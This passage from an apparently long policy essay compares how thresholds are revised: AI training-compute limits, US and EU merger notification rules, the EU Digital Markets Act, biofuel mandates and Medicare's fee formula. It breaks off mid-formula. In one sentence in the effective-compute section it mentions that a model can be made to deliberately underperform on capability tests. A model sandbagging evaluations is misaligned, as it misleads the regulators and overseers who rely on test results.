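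Missing one such model would matter far more under this agreement than under the EU's law. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model that the threshold missed, but under Barnett's agreement, finding the model late might not help much.

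Lowering the limit works only up to a point. If efficiency keeps improving, a dangerous model may eventually need so little compute that someone could train it on a single consumer graphics card, and no government could monitor all of those. Barnett would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Governments would then be trying to keep the threshold's premise true instead of revising the number when the premise fails. This would be much more intrusive than a compute limit, because inspectors might have to track researchers and interview them about their work. The policy would also fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

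Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a similar "Compute Pause Button" and say more about how to revise the number. An expert panel would meet regularly, and regulators would have the power to act quickly on its advice. The panel would track results on a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. Test results would not directly determine which models to stop, because tests cannot detect risks that nobody has thought of. The proposal does not specify which tests to use, and it adds a substantial safety margin because current tests are imprecise.

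Applying this logic to the AI Act would extend duties that lawmakers designed for OpenAI and Google to companies with a tiny fraction of their budgets. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental price, a run of 3.7 × 10^23 operations would cost about $260,000. A systemic-risk threshold at that level would be close to the 10^23 at which, under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally begins to count as general-purpose at all, and a threshold of 10^22 would be below it. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set a threshold lower still, by a factor of about ten, to allow for later improvements to a finished model.

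### Effective compute

Some researchers have proposed stating the threshold in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a base year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this to adjusting for inflation. A law could refer to 10^25 operations of "2023-level" compute, much as economists refer to 2023 dollars. If efficiency had tripled each year, a developer who used 4 × 10^23 operations in 2026 would multiply that by 27 to get about 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

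As methods improve, this index lowers the threshold in raw operations. That suits a law meant to target a fixed level of capability, but would work against one meant to follow the frontier or limit the number of regulated firms.

The main difficulty is calculating the multiplier. Statisticians measure inflation using an agreed basket of goods, but AI researchers have no equivalent. They could use a model's errors in predicting text, which are easy to measure and fall smoothly with more compute but are a poor guide to what the model can do in the world. Tests of practical abilities are more relevant to risk, but developers can game them, for example by making a model deliberately underperform. The results also depend on how the questions are worded and whether the model is tested before or after fine-tuning.

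Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show how much depends on the reference point. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of capability, and assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a developer gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. They then measured how fast b was rising among the most capable models. The yearly efficiency gain is e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the yearly rise in b. Their central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a gain of about sixfold.

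Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in it have large effects. Ho and colleagues get a fourfold gain a year when they use only Meta's Llama 2 models as the reference, and a twentyfold gain when they use only Llama 3.1. Over three years, these rates would reduce 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^23 or 1.3 × 10^21, respectively. The researchers are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. A company whose legal duties depended on the choice of reference would have a strong incentive to challenge it.

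There may be no single multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the recent gain came from methods that help more in larger runs. If so, small and large runs that use the same methods would need different multipliers.

Heim and Koessler call effective compute highly promising but advise against using it in regulation for now, partly because checking it could expose a company's trade secrets. They consider it more useful inside companies, which can use it to decide when to pause training and run safety tests.

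### When better defenses justify a higher threshold

Even a threshold meant to catch dangerous models need not fall as fast as efficiency rises. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as the upper limit on how fast it should fall, because a model's danger also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can withstand that misuse. For example, if AI helps defenders fix software flaws faster than it helps attackers exploit them, a model with a given hacking ability becomes less dangerous over time.

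This effect could be strong enough that the threshold should rise even though algorithms have improved. Suppose that in 2023 society could cope with models up to the capability that 10^25 operations could then produce, and that by 2026 its defenses have improved enough to cope with models that would have taken 10^27 operations in 2023. If efficiency has tripled every year, developers can build those models in 2026 with 10^27 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^25, operations. The threshold should then rise almost fourfold.

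It is hard to know when defenses have improved that much. Defenses improve unevenly, and faster software repairs do not protect against a model that helps someone design a pathogen. A single threshold for general-purpose models has to reflect the danger that society is least prepared for, so regulators would need evidence about each serious risk before raising the threshold on this ground. Heim and Koessler add that if society adapts too slowly, a threshold below the frontier may be warranted. They also criticize the AI Act's instructions for amending the threshold for mentioning technological developments but not society's defenses or better knowledge of which models are risky.

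## How have antitrust thresholds been revised?

Compute thresholds are only three years old, but merger thresholds have been revised for fifty years. Merger thresholds determine when merging companies must notify the authorities, and they rest on premises about the value of money, which companies matter, and how much harm a small deal can do. In the United States, inflation made the threshold cover too many deals, so Congress raised it. In the EU, the threshold missed deals that worried regulators, and the European Commission tried to review those deals without changing the threshold.

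### The American deal-size threshold

Before 1976, US antitrust agencies often learned of mergers from the newspapers. Companies with a legally doubtful deal had reason to close it quickly and quietly, because courts find it hard to separate businesses once they have combined. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, describes how El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in a market. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

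The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires merging companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for up to 30 days, before closing. The Act did not change which mergers are legal, and the agencies may still challenge a deal that the companies did not have to report.

Congress exempted deals worth less than $15 million if the smaller company had less than $10 million in assets. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, a summary of his research on kidney dialysis clinics, the economist Thomas Wollmann reviews the House and Senate debates and finds that legislators believed only very large mergers could harm competition enough to deserve scrutiny.

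The exemption thus rested on the premises that $15 million would remain a large sum and that small deals were harmless. Inflation undermined the first premise, as US consumer prices roughly tripled between 1976 and 2000. A $15 million deal in 2000 was therefore worth about $5 million in 1976 dollars. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) counts an average of 2,972 notifications a year from 1994 to 2000, more than half of them for deals under $50 million. In 2000 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million, effective February 2001, and ordered the FTC to adjust it every year from 2005 in line with gross national product. Notifications fell to an average of 955 a year between 2002 and 2011.

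With the increase, Congress exempted some deals that the 1976 law, adjusted for inflation, would have covered. The $15 million threshold from 1976 was worth about $45 million in 2000, close to the new one. But Wollmann explains in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that the $10 million asset test was the one that mattered for a typical company, whose price is close to the book value of its assets. The equivalent of that test in 2000 was only about $30 million.

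The annual adjustment has widened the exemption further because it follows national product, which grows with population and productivity as well as prices. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026), the threshold is now $133.9 million, about 2.7 times the figure Congress chose. Consumer prices have risen by roughly three-quarters since the base year, so a threshold that followed prices would be under $90 million. The threshold tends to rise every year except in recessions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026).

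### What happened to the deals that became exempt

Wollmann used the 2001 change to test the other premise, that small deals are harmless. He could not just compare deals slightly below $50 million with deals slightly above it, because negotiators like round numbers. His data contain 293 deals at exactly $50 million and only a handful within $100,000 on either side.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, instead made three comparisons at once. He compared the years before the change with the years after it. He compared deals that lost their duty to notify with larger deals that had to notify throughout. And within each group he compared mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to reduce competition, with all other mergers:

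effect = (extra growth of same-industry mergers among newly exempt deals) − (extra growth of same-industry mergers among deals that always had to notify)

The last comparison matters because merger activity rises and falls with the economy and the stock market. A boom would affect both kinds of merger and both sizes of deal, so the subtraction removes its effect. The remaining change affected only deals between likely competitors that no longer required notification.

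The change led to an estimated 324 more same-industry mergers a year. The estimate fell to 235 when Wollmann left out deals above $150 million, which may be poor comparisons for a $40 million deal, and to 241 when he left out software companies. The increase was 21% to 25% in these two checks. He puts the output of the companies bought in the extra mergers at roughly $50 billion over ten years.

Investigations of newly exempt deals fell from an average of 160 a year to 12. Wollmann's counts support Congress's premise that small deals raised concerns less often. Before the change, the agencies investigated about 8% of the notified deals under $50 million, compared with 23% of the larger ones. But there were so many small deals that they produced about a third of all investigations based on notifications. By raising the threshold, Congress removed those investigations along with well over half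 of the paperwork.

Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but disputes the implications. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and these codes are far broader than the markets antitrust authorities analyze. Stapp cites a comparison with 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s. In 52 of them, the industry covered by the code was at least 100 times the apparent size of the affected market. Companies may also have bought more small rivals because doing so had become cheaper and less uncertain, and not all such purchases are harmful. The agencies blocked so few mergers, 13 a year before the change and 9 a year after, that the data cannot show whether enforcement in the courts weakened. Wollmann wrote that his findings did not determine the best threshold, since exemptions also save companies and agencies money.

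His dialysis study addresses part of this criticism. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week and go to a clinic nearby, so Wollmann could define each local market and measure what happened to patients. A market might consist of two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each, so the owner of one could buy the other and end competition with a purchase far below the threshold. About 4,000 clinics changed hands between 1996 and 2017, and companies had to report only about half of these purchases. When a reported purchase would have left a highly concentrated market, the FTC required the buyer to give up clinics almost 90% of the time. It almost never did so for exempt purchases, even when the buyer gained a monopoly.

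After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, dialysis patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalization rate rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that making every purchase reportable would have produced $2.1 billion in benefits for $10 million in extra agency costs. This comparison omits companies' compliance costs, and dialysis is unusually favorable to his argument because its markets are so local. Still, the estimated benefits would exceed the costs even after a considerable correction.

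The threshold also affects how much companies disclose. In *Strategic announcements*, Wollmann found that companies published no price for about 60% of the deals in his data, and that after 2001 such deals became nearly 50% more common relative to deals with a published price. Law firms had advised clients that a public announcement could alert the authorities. Regulators who set a threshold too high may therefore lose some of the public information that would show them their mistake.

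Later research makes more cautious causal claims. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* compares industries over two decades according to how much the 2000 law affected them. It associates the law with a shift toward same-industry deals and repeat buyers, consistent with Wollmann's argument, but also toward larger deals. The pattern differs sharply between goods and services.

Congress has not lowered the threshold, but several states have acted on their own. Washington enacted a notice law covering all industries, and California and Colorado followed. Others, such as Oregon and Illinois, have programs for health care deals. The federal agencies can also ask about past deals. In 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest US technology companies to list their acquisitions over the previous decade, and they disclosed more than 1,000 that they had not been required to report.

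### Europe's turnover thresholds

The EU's Merger Regulation, which dates from 1989, measures the companies' turnover instead of the price of the deal. Turnover was a proxy for a company's importance in the market. Under the regulation's main test, the Commission reviews a merger if the companies together have worldwide turnover above €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. Smaller deals fall to the member states, most of which had turnover tests of their own.

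Facebook's purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014 showed that revenue can be a poor proxy for a deal's importance. WhatsApp had hundreds of millions of users but revenue of only about $10 million a year, and Facebook agreed to pay about $19 billion for it. The deal did not meet the EU thresholds. The Commission was able to review it only because it was reportable in three member states and Facebook asked for a single EU review instead. The Commission approved the deal.

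A turnover threshold low enough to catch Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp would also have caught thousands of ordinary small businesses. Germany and Austria therefore added tests in 2017 based on the value of the deal, set at €400 million in Germany and €200 million in Austria, for targets with significant activity in the country. The price reflects what the buyer expects the target to become, so it can reveal the importance of a company that has few sales yet.

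The Commission had identified a similar problem. According to *Illumina & GRAIL v/ Commission*, a presentation by a Commission official (Schwager, 2024), a 2016 evaluation found a gap that let purchases of innovative start-ups escape review at both EU and national level. The Commission chose to reinterpret an existing provision rather than propose a new threshold. Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner for competition, announced the change on September 11, 2020.

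### The attempt to reinterpret Article 22

Article 22 of the Merger Regulation lets a member state ask the Commission to examine a merger below the EU thresholds if it affects trade between member states and threatens competition in the state making the request. In March 2021 the Commission issued guidance setting out a new policy of encouraging such requests, even from states whose own laws gave them no power over the deal. In effect, a merger of any size could come under EU review.

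Ten days after Vestager's speech, Illumina, a US genetic analysis company, announced that it would pay $8 billion for Grail, which was developing blood tests to detect cancer early. Grail had no turnover anywhere in the world, so the deal met neither the EU thresholds nor those of any member state. After receiving a complaint, the Commission invited national authorities to refer the deal. France did so, and Belgium, Greece, the Netherlands, Iceland and Norway joined.

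The Commission accepted the case in April 2021 and prohibited the merger in 2022. It also fined Illumina €432 million for completing the purchase during the review. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, upheld the Commission's jurisdiction in July 2022. On September 3, 2024, the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and annulled the Commission's decisions to take the case.

The Court of Justice first found the wording of Article 22 too short and general to settle the question, so it looked at the provision's history, context and purpose. The drafting documents called it the "Dutch clause". It was meant for countries that, like the Netherlands in 1989, had no merger control and wanted the Commission to act for them. Lawmakers later also used it to spare companies several national reviews of one deal. None of the documents presented it as a way to correct thresholds that missed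 harmful mergers.

The context supported the same reading. When the Commission takes a case under Article 22, it acts in place of the member state. If a deal falls below a member state's own thresholds, that state has no power over the deal to transfer to the Commission.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) calls thresholds "an important guarantee of foreseeability and legal certainty" for companies, which must be able to determine easily whether they need a review and from whom. MLex's *Illumina's EU court win sees judges stand up for dealmakers' rights* reports that the judges considered turnover thresholds to be of "cardinal importance". Under the Commission's policy, a merger could fall below every national threshold and still face a review.

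The Court of Justice accepted that the EU thresholds might be missing harmful deals but held that the Commission could not fix this by interpretation. It ruled that "it is for the EU legislature alone" to review the thresholds or create a safeguard for deals below them (quoted in González-Díaz, Snelders and colleagues, 2024, *Illumina/GRAIL*). Article 1(4) and (5) of the Merger Regulation already provides a procedure for revising the thresholds, which the General Court had overlooked. The Commission reports on how the thresholds are working and may propose changes, and the Council, which represents national governments, adopts them by qualified majority. Member states remain free to lower their own thresholds.

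González-Díaz and colleagues, who represented Illumina, suspect that the Commission avoided the revision procedure because it feared that governments would use it to make other changes to the Regulation. They reply that the procedure allows a change to the thresholds alone, and that the Commission has used it before.

### What governments and the Commission have done since

The Commission withdrew its other decisions against Illumina, including the prohibition and the fine, within three days of the judgment. The judgment came too late to save the merger because Illumina had already spun off Grail in June 2024, after losing a case in the United States, according to Stibbe's *Killing three birds with one stone*.

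Vestager maintained that the gap was real. The European Commission's statement on the day of the judgment cited its 2021 evaluation, which had found that some deals below the thresholds could harm competition. The Commission now relies on member states to refer such deals. Schwager lists eight states, including Italy, Ireland, Denmark and Sweden, whose authorities can call in a deal below the usual thresholds. A state that calls in a deal under its own law can then refer it to the Commission under Article 22. In late 2024, the Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company, after a referral from Italy, and approved it.

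Call-in powers let authorities review deals that no numerical threshold would catch, but they bring back some of the uncertainty the court objected to. A company buying a start-up now has to guess whether one of several national authorities might review the deal. González-Díaz and colleagues predicted that references based on these powers would lead to further litigation.

The Commission and national authorities can also challenge a completed merger as an abuse of a dominant position, as the Court of Justice confirmed in its 2023 *Towercast* judgment. They can do so only if the buyer already dominates a market, and only after the companies have combined, whereas premerger notice was supposed to let authorities act earlier. In October 2024 Schwager mentioned revising the EU thresholds only as a longer-term possibility.

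### The Digital Markets Act's gatekeeper numbers

When the EU wrote the Digital Markets Act in 2022, it paired its numbers with a way to contest them. The Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", the companies that control major online platforms. A gatekeeper must meet three conditions, and the Act presumes each from a number:

| Legal condition | Presumed if the company has |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and the same service in at least three member states |
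| An important gateway between businesses and their customers | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

A company can qualify on either turnover or market value, so one with few sales can still be covered, which avoids the WhatsApp problem. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that does not meet the thresholds, as it did in April 2024 for iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets.

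A company that meets the thresholds can try to rebut the presumption. Under Article 3(5) it must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that "manifestly call into question" the presumption. In February 2024 the Commission accepted such arguments for Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing search engine and Edge browser, deciding that they were not important gateways although all three met the thresholds.

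ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, did not dispute that it met the numerical thresholds. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven*, it argued among other things that it had no ecosystem of linked services to exploit and that TikTok's users also used other social networks. The General Court rejected the challenge in July 2024, eight months after ByteDance brought it. The judges required arguments that show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is wrong.

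ByteDance appealed, and at the hearing in May 2026 it argued that thresholds meant for entrenched giants were catching fast-growing challengers. According to Courthouse News, the Commission answered that the law was supposed to reach platforms before they became untouchable. The two sides disagreed about the premise behind the thresholds. Catching a challenger is an error if size is meant to show that a company is already entrenched, but it is the intended result if size is meant as an early warning.

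On October 15, 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended dismissing the appeal. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard but added a safeguard. Under the Act, the Commission "may" open a market investigation when a company presents strong enough arguments, and Biondi interprets this to mean that it must. Schrepel, a critic of the Act, objects that the company bears a heavier burden than in ordinary EU competition law and must produce all its evidence at the start. The judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, and should rule in the coming months.

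How a regulator counts users can matter as much as the threshold. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the General Court upheld the Commission's decision to treat Apple's app stores for its different devices as one service. The stores' users are therefore counted together, whereas a smaller store counted alone could fall below the threshold of 45 million users.

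### Concentration levels that agencies set themselves

The US agencies also use thresholds that no statute contains. Their merger guidelines explain when they will presume that a merger harms competition, and the main measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of every company's market share in percent:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A merger between companies with market shares of a and b percent raises the index by 2ab. In a market of six equal companies, the index is about 1,670. If two of them merge, it rises by about 560, to about 2,220.

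In its 1982 guidelines, the Justice Department classified a market as highly concentrated if the index was above 1,800. In 2010 the two agencies raised this level to 2,500, closer to the level at which they had been challenging mergers in practice. In 2023 they returned to 1,800, explaining that experience since 2010 had shown the original level to be the better measure of risk. They presumed harm above that level if the merger raised the index by more than 100. The merger in the example would therefore have merited scrutiny under the 2010 guidelines but would have been presumed illegal under those of 2023. Economists had pressed for the change. Nancy L. Rose of MIT and a co-author argued that the agencies were too optimistic about the efficiencies from mergers, so their concentration thresholds were probably too lax.

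The agencies could make both changes, and reverse the first, without Congress because the guidelines are not binding. A judge may reject the presumption, and a company that crosses 1,800 has not broken any rule. The agencies would find it hard to set a duty to notify, enforced by daily fines, so informally.

### Who noticed, who acted and how long it took

| Threshold | What failed | Who acted | How long it took |
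|---|---|---|---|
| US, $15 million (1976) | The value of money | Congress | 24 years |
| US, $50 million (2000) | The belief that small deals are harmless | Some states, but not Congress | 18 years until Wollmann's 2019 study |
| EU turnover thresholds | Sales as a sign of importance | Germany and Austria, then the Commission, unlawfully | 3 years after WhatsApp in Germany and Austria; 6 years until Vestager's announcement |
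| US concentration levels (2010) | Confidence that mergers below 2,500 were mostly safe | The agencies | 13 years |

The agencies could see that the $15 million threshold had become too low because they received unnecessary notifications, and the companies that had to prepare them had reason to complain. A threshold that is too high produces no such signal. The agencies received no notifications from the buyers of dialysis clinics, and Wollmann needed a commercial database of tens of thousands of mergers and about ten years of data from after the change to find its effect. WhatsApp was an exception because its $19 billion price was widely reported, as the company had almost no revenue.

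Revision is biased toward higher thresholds because the companies a threshold covers know what it costs them, while patients at a clinic that has lost its only competitor are unlikely to know that a notification rule contributed. The annual adjustment in US law adds to the bias, since the FTC raises the threshold without having to ask whether the newly exempt deals are harmless.

The speed of each response depended mostly on who had the power to act. Germany and Austria legislated within three years because each needed only its own parliament's approval, and the US agencies could act without a legislature. The Commission had a revision procedure but needed a qualified majority of governments to use it. It instead chose a route it controlled and spent four years on a policy that the Court of Justice then annulled.

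## What happens when a law writes a forecast into its numbers?

Congress set the merger thresholds of 1976 and 2000 for the economy of the day. Lawmakers can also write the change they expect into the law, as a different number for each future year or as a formula that produces one. This saves them from returning to the subject if they predict well, but the predictions in two US laws were poor. The 2007 version of the Renewable Fuel Standard listed how much biofuel the country had to use each year until 2022. A 1997 formula, the Sustainable Growth Rate, tied doctors' fees under Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, to the growth of the economy.

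### Sixteen billion gallons of a fuel nobody sold

The Renewable Fuel Standard requires oil refiners and importers to get a minimum volume of fuel made from plants and waste into the nation's supply. They prove compliance using tradable credits, roughly one per gallon. Congress created the program in 2005 and enlarged it in 2007, setting a schedule that rose from 9 billion gallons in 2008 to 36 billion in 2022.

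Cellulosic biofuel, which is made from fibrous plant material such as switchgrass and crop waste, made up 16 billion of those 36 billion gallons. No company was producing it commercially in 2007, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Cir. 2013). Congress nonetheless required 100 million gallons in 2010 and 500 million in 2012.

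The table compares the scheduled volumes with those the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required and those the industry produced, in millions of gallons adjusted to the energy content of ethanol.

| Year | Schedule in the 2007 law | EPA's requirement | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6 (later rescinded) | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.5 (struck down in court) | About 0.02 |
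| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 191 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 | 315 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 506 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 669 |

The scheduled and required volumes come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2022). The 2012 output comes from *DC Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on Biofuels Targets* (2013), a legal blog article. The later figures are credit counts from *RFS2 Mandates and Net RINs Generated for Cellulosic Biofuels*, published by the US Energy Department's Alternative Fuels Data Center.

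In 2022 the industry produced about 4% of the scheduled volume, and most of that was not the fuel Congress had forecast. Congress had counted on liquid fuel from grasses and crop waste, but output of it stayed small. Most of the category since 2014 has been gas from landfills, sewage plants and farm waste, which EPA began to accept as cellulosic fuel that year.

The Congressional Research Service attributes the shortfall to a lack of private investment, technical setbacks, logistical problems and uneven federal support. It adds that Congress wrote the schedule when investors were more willing to finance new fuel technologies than they later were. The forecast therefore depended on financing as well as technology.

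Congress did better with fuels that companies already knew how to make. Corn ethanol and biodiesel met their scheduled volumes in most years. But most American car engines were not designed for gasoline containing more than 10% ethanol, so by 2014 producers could make more ethanol than drivers could use.

### Three ways to lower the numbers

Congress knew the schedule might be wrong and gave EPA three main ways to depart from it. Under one of them, the cellulosic waiver, if EPA projects that output in the coming year will fall short of the scheduled volume, it must lower the requirement to its projection. It may also lower the broader requirements that cellulosic fuel counts toward, by up to the same amount. It must offer refiners credits to buy in place of the missing fuel.

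The general waiver is optional and harder to justify. EPA may use it if enforcing the volumes would severely harm the economy or environment of the country or part of it, or if there is "an inadequate domestic supply". States and refiners can petition for it, and it lapses after a year unless EPA renews it.

The third provision, the reset, is a trigger clause, which changes a number or requires its review when a stated event occurs. If EPA waives at least 20% of a volume for two years in a row, or at least 50% in a single year, it must rewrite the remaining volumes in the schedule. It must consult the Secretaries of Agriculture and Energy and weigh factors such as environmental effects, energy security, expected production and the cost to drivers.

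The cellulosic waiver worked from the start, but the first reset took twelve years. In 2010 EPA cut the cellulosic volume by 93.5%, far more than the 50% needed for a reset. The statute, however, barred any reset before 2016, and EPA first used one in its rule for 2020 to 2022 (EPA 2022), published in the last year of the schedule. EPA cut the program's total volume by 18.6% in 2016 and 19.7% in 2017, just below the 20% that would have counted toward a reset. The cuts passed 20% only in 2018 and 2019. Whether or not EPA kept the earlier cuts below 20% on purpose, Congress had made the trigger depend on decisions by the same agency that would have to carry out the reset.

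### What the courts allowed

The cellulosic waiver replaced Congress's forecast with a yearly forecast by EPA, and a dispute soon arose over how EPA should make it. EPA projected 6.6 million gallons of cellulosic biofuel for 2011, but output was zero. For 2012 it projected 8.65 million gallons before the adjustment for energy content, although the government's energy statisticians had projected 6.9 million. EPA explained that it had weighed the uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry", since a low figure might depress the market.

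The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, sued, and in January 2013 the D.C. Circuit struck down the projection. The judges held that "projected" calls for a prediction of what will happen, and that EPA had failed to take "neutral aim at accuracy". EPA could depart from the statisticians' estimate and use information from fuel producers, but it could not deliberately favor overestimates over underestimates.

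The judges accepted that agencies may set standards that force companies to develop new technology, but such standards put pressure on the companies that can develop it. Here the pressure fell on refiners, who could do nothing about a cellulosic plant that failed to open. The court summed up EPA's message to the plants as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The biofuel industry had argued that the challenge came too late because EPA had used the same method a year earlier. The court replied that a prediction method can become less reasonable the longer an agency uses it despite its results.

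EPA's later forecasts were much better. Output fell 17% short of the requirement in 2016 and 19% short in 2017, then exceeded it by 9% in 2018. The comparison is fair only for years in which EPA set the requirement in advance. EPA published the 2014 requirement in late 2015 and set it at the actual volume. It also set the 2020 and 2021 requirements retroactively at actual volumes, and admitted that a requirement for a past year could not encourage anyone to produce more fuel.

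The second dispute was about ethanol. In its rule for 2014 to 2016, EPA lowered the total volume with the cellulosic waiver, then further with the general waiver. It reasoned that supply was "inadequate" if drivers could not use the fuel, either because filling stations did not sell it or because car engines could not burn it.

The D.C. Circuit rejected this reading in *Americans for Clean Energy v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017). The opinion gives an example in which the law requires 10 million gallons and producers can deliver 10 million, but stations can distribute only 9 million and drivers want only 8 million. Under EPA's reading, the agency could cut the requirement to 8 million. The court held that supply means the fuel available to refiners, importers and blenders, so limited distribution or demand does not make supply inadequate, and the requirement stays at 10 million.

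The court relied partly on the drafting history. The House had passed a version that also allowed a waiver for inadequate "distribution capacity", but the final law left those words out. The judges also reasoned that Congress wanted rising requirements to push companies to find ways to sell more renewable fuel, and that this pressure disappears if weak demand lowers the requirement. EPA objected that refiners might face large costs without any increase in the use of renewable fuel. The court answered that the waiver for severe harm and the reset addressed such cases, and that only Congress could repair the program if it was flawed.

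The same 2017 opinion confirmed that EPA could still consider demand under the cellulosic waiver, where the statute gives it broad discretion, so the limits on a correction depended on which provision EPA used. EPA also took years to restore the 500 million gallons it had wrongly removed from the 2016 requirement, adding back half in 2022 and half in 2023.

### After the schedule ended

Congress listed no volumes for years after 2022 and left EPA to set them, within limits, using the same factors as for a reset. Advanced biofuels, the cleaner group that includes cellulosic fuel, must make up at least 27.3% of the total, their share in 2022. EPA must also set each cellulosic volume on the assumption that it will not need to waive that volume later.

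EPA has still had to waive part of the cellulosic requirement. Its *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), the rule for 2026 and 2027, lowered the 2025 cellulosic volume from 1.38 billion to 1.21 billion gallons' worth of credits, after a similar waiver for 2024. EPA also changed its forecasting method and set volumes for two years instead of three, because longer forecasts are more uncertain and retroactive corrections undermine investors' confidence. *EPA Releases Full Guidance on Record High RVO for 2026, 2027* (2026), from the fuel-price news service OPIS, reports new cellulosic volumes of 1.36 billion for 2026 and 1.43 billion for 2027. The 2027 volume is about 9% of what Congress had scheduled for 2022.

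Forecasts made a year or two ahead have missed by up to about a fifth, while the fifteen-year forecast missed by a factor of 24. EPA still misses its deadlines. The law requires it to publish volumes 14 months before the year begins, but the 2026 volumes appeared in April 2026. Refiners and biofuel producers also continue to sue, often from opposite sides. The D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld the volumes for 2020 to 2022, and the D.C. Circuit (2025) largely upheld those for 2023 to 2025. A refiners' association challenged the latest rule within two months.

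### A formula for doctors' fees

Medicare pays doctors by multiplying a score for each service by a dollar amount called the conversion factor, which is the same for all services. In the Balanced Budget Act of 1997, Congress adopted the Sustainable Growth Rate to control total spending on these services. The spending target grew each year with the cost of running a medical practice, the number of patients in traditional Medicare, real economic output per person, and changes in the law. Fees rose with doctors' costs if spending stayed on target, but if it exceeded the target, the formula reduced the conversion factor until spending was back on target.

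The factual premise, partly a forecast and partly a wish, was that the amount of care per patient could grow at about the same rate as the economy. In practice, doctors ordered more scans and tests, and care per patient grew considerably faster than the economy. The formula also gave individual doctors no reason to hold back, because a doctor who ordered fewer tests lost the income from them, while any fee cut depended on what hundreds of thousands of other doctors did.

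From 2001 the adjustment worked like this, with "gap" meaning the target minus actual spending:

adjustment = 0.75 × (last year's gap ÷ last year's spending) + 0.33 × (total gap since 1996 ÷ last year's spending, scaled up by this year's target growth)

The adjustment could not go above +3% or below −7%, and Medicare combined it with the rise in practice costs. If the target is $100 billion and doctors bill $104 billion, the formula gives an adjustment of about −4.1%. If Congress cancels that cut, and the target then grows by 5% and spending by 7%, the next year's gap is $6.3 billion and the total gap is $10.3 billion. The formula now gives −7.1%, so the −7% limit applies. If practice costs rise by 2%, fees must fall by 1 − (1.02 × 0.93), or about 5%.

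Because the second term added up every past excess, the excess behind a cancelled cut still counted in later years. At first the formula favored doctors. The economy was booming, and fees rose by about 5% a year in 2000 and 2001. After growth slowed, the conversion factor fell from $38.26 to $36.20 in 2002, a cut of just over 5% and the only large one that Congress allowed to stand.

Some of the trouble came from ordinary forecasting errors. Medicare's administrators set the targets for 1998 and 1999 too low because they underestimated enrollment and economic growth, and they concluded that the law gave them no power to correct the figures afterward. Congress granted that power in early 2003, and the correction turned a scheduled cut of 4.4% into an increase of about 1.6%.

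### How the cuts grew

After that, Congress overrode the formula every year. Its first overrides raised fees for a year or two without raising the spending target, so the extra spending widened the gap between the two. From 2007 it usually told Medicare to calculate later fees as if the override had never happened. When an override expired, fees would then drop to where they would have been if every earlier cut had taken effect.

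Successive cuts of 5% therefore compounded:

scheduled cut after n postponed years ≈ 1 − 0.95^n

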